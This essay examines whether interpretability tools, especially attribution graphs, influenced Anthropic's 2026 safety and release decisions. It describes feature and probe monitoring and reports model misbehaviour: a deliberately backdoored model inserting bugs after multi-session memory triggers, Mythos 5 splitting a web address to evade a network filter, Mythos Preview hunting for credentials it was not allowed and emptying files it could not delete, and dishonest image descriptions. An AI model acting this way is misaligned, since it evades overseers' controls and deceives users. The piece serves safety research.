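Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026) is a separate assessment of a much more capable model. Interpretability again played a supporting role. Anthropic drew some reassurance about its earlier models from the "limited amount" of interpretability work it had done on them. It gave more attention to steering, which it used to check whether Mythos Preview behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

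For that check, researchers weakened the model's representations of being tested and ran the audits again. Misaligned behavior increased modestly in some areas, particularly cooperation with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic treated this as some evidence against hidden misalignment, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect it. Its main protection against the problem was data from real use inside the company, where the model had no artificial test to recognize.

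The same document describes a model that Anthropic had trained to insert bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this behavior, although the company's monitoring did. Anthropic concluded that its audits may miss behavior that occurs rarely or never in the situations they cover.

The same limit applies to attribution graphs. A graph of an ordinary coding session could be perfectly accurate and still show nothing wrong, because the harmful computation would not have happened in that session. Better transcoders would not fix this, because researchers would first have to find the sequence of sessions that triggered the behavior.

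### Tools that led to changes in training

In three of the system cards Anthropic published from April to June 2026, the sections on model internals rely mainly on methods other than attribution graphs.

| Release | Tools described | Reported effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Sparse autoencoder features, emotion and persona vectors, steering, activation verbalizers | Some fixes after monitoring features |
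| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Sparse autoencoder features, logit lens, steering, activation verbalizers | Some fixes after monitoring features |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June | Probes and activation verbalizers | Some fixes after monitoring with probes |

"Activation verbalizer" is Anthropic's newer name for its version of the activation oracle. A logit lens shows which output tokens a model's activity at an intermediate layer already favors.

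According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), researchers chose features to monitor for concerns such as deception, unsafe behavior and cheating on tasks. They regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which one of the features was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

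In one flagged transcript, Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered this plan. The result was acceptable, but the researchers worried that rewarding this behavior could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as important.

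Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, though it does not say whether this was one of them. It never used the features as a training signal. Anthropic does not list the fixes, but they are clearer evidence of a safety decision than anything it has reported for attribution graphs.

Anthropic continued this monitoring for Opus 4.8 (*System Card: Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026). For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. Attribution graphs would be impractical for this because each one explains a single output and is slow to read.

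The work of preparing the tools probably matters too. For Mythos Preview, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a single middle layer. An attribution graph needs features from many layers, and because a model changes throughout training, the researchers would also have to check that those features still fit the model.

#### What happens after an alert

Monitoring finds suspicious transcripts, but someone still has to work out what happened in them. Attribution graphs seem better suited to this work than to monitoring, since it involves fewer transcripts. However, Anthropic has mostly described using other tools for it.

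For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had a Claude model automatically investigate flagged transcripts using features, the logit lens and a search tool. In one transcript, the model described an image that was not there. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, although a "missing attachment" feature was active. Anthropic called cases like this knowing dishonesty, but did not assume that the model had a strategic reason to deceive.

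Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a similar investigator that relied mainly on an activation verbalizer. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then broke the web address into pieces to get past the filter. The verbalizer's output described this as a trick to bypass the filter.

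Such a description can reveal a problem that is missing from the written reasoning. But verbalizers' descriptions can also contain made-up details, and Anthropic cautions that they show only what the model associates with its situation, not whether it is acting on those associations. An attribution graph, backed by an intervention, could in principle show whether the representation of bypassing the filter helped produce the command.

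In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that moderately strengthening this feature made the search less likely, because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means.

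The same feature apparently made the dangerous action available to the model and helped it recognize that the action was wrong. Detecting the feature with a monitor would not show which effect would be stronger in a particular case. An attribution graph might separate the two paths, although the technical limits involving error nodes and attention would still apply.

Even with simpler tools, the researchers could rarely trace increases in some kinds of misaligned behavior during training to particular representations. The effects of individual features often changed as training went on. A plain text search sometimes worked better, finding training examples that had rewarded very similar behavior.

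### Who and what decided the releases

The published reasons for these releases don't include an attribution graph as a deciding factor. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, chose the required level of safeguards based mainly on the model's capabilities. Anthropic found that some kinds of misaligned behavior had increased, including the ability to conceal sabotage, but said none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment.

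The clearest restriction was Anthropic's decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic based this decision on tests of the model's abilities and would not have needed an explanation of how it found the weaknesses.

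Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff widely use an early version of the model, the first time it had done so. The reasons were again the model's expected capabilities and the concern that it might damage the company's systems.

In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms that share the same weights but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public with classifiers that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners without the relevant restrictions. Anthropic attributes the separate releases to the model's powerful capabilities and the risk of misuse, not to anything it found inside the model.

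These decisions mostly concerned what a model could do to help someone cause harm. Attribution graphs are better suited to explaining why a model behaved as it did. They would be more likely to affect a release if a developer found signs that a model had a dangerous goal and had to decide whether it really did. The public accounts of these releases describe no such case.

Attribution graphs may have changed a safety decision even though no public document reports that they did. Researchers may have used graphs in work that Anthropic never published, and the company removed some material from its risk reports before releasing them.

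More documents have also come out since June 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those two models, also mentions Opus 5 and an Anthropic risk report from August 2026. The documents for these later models could describe uses of attribution graphs that the earlier ones did not. Anthropic's documents also cannot show whether other developers have used the method in safety decisions.

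### The dispute over practical value

Some critics never expected this kind of research to contribute much to safety. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large model may be too complex to reduce to a mechanism a person can follow. They compared AI models to other complex systems, where knowing the parts often does little to explain the whole. They favored a top-down approach that studies broad patterns of activity across a network.

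In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described moving away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. They wanted to work on problems that matter directly for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

Anthropic's record supports much of this advice. Probes and single features led to training fixes, while attribution graphs have only explained particular outputs. Researchers steered models with vectors computed from contrasting pairs of prompts, which is close to the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. When the researchers investigated why Mythos Preview had become more prone to some kinds of misbehavior, a text search sometimes worked better than studying the model's internals.

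The record gives less support to dismissing mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Sparse autoencoders came out of the same effort to break models into understandable parts, and monitoring their features revealed problems that Anthropic then fixed. Simpler methods have also produced ambiguous results. When researchers weakened Opus 4.8's representations of being tested, misaligned behavior increased, but it also increased somewhat when they weakened unrelated representations. The steering itself made the model's outputs worse, so only part of the increase can be attributed to reduced awareness of being tested.

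Anthropic's position is more modest than the one the critics attack. In its February risk report, Anthropic accepts that mechanistic interpretability cannot yet fully explain a model's goals and reasoning, but argues that the methods can still explain many kinds of behavior and have been useful in assessing alignment.

The misreported tool result is the best example for that view. Features for deception had raised suspicion, and the activation oracle's description seemed to confirm it. Only the graph pointed to the calculation the model had made before calling the tool. Someone using just the other two methods could easily have concluded that the model intended to deceive. Once the graph had suggested another explanation, though, a few well-chosen prompts might have been enough to test it.

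Outside criticism of Anthropic's assessments also suggests where graphs could help. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that reading a model's chain of thought misses any reasoning the model does not write down. It also objects that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This concern also applies to the Claude-based investigators that now examine flagged transcripts. An attribution graph does not depend on a Claude model's interpretation of the text, unless a Claude model is used to label the graph's features.

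The practical value of graphs would be much easier to judge if developers recorded their plans before making each graph and their actions afterwards. In the tool case, such a record would have shown whether Anthropic had planned a wider search for deception and then dropped it. A second team could also investigate the same behavior using only prompts, probes and a search of the training data. If that team reached the same decision sooner, the graph would have added little, even if it explained the behavior correctly.
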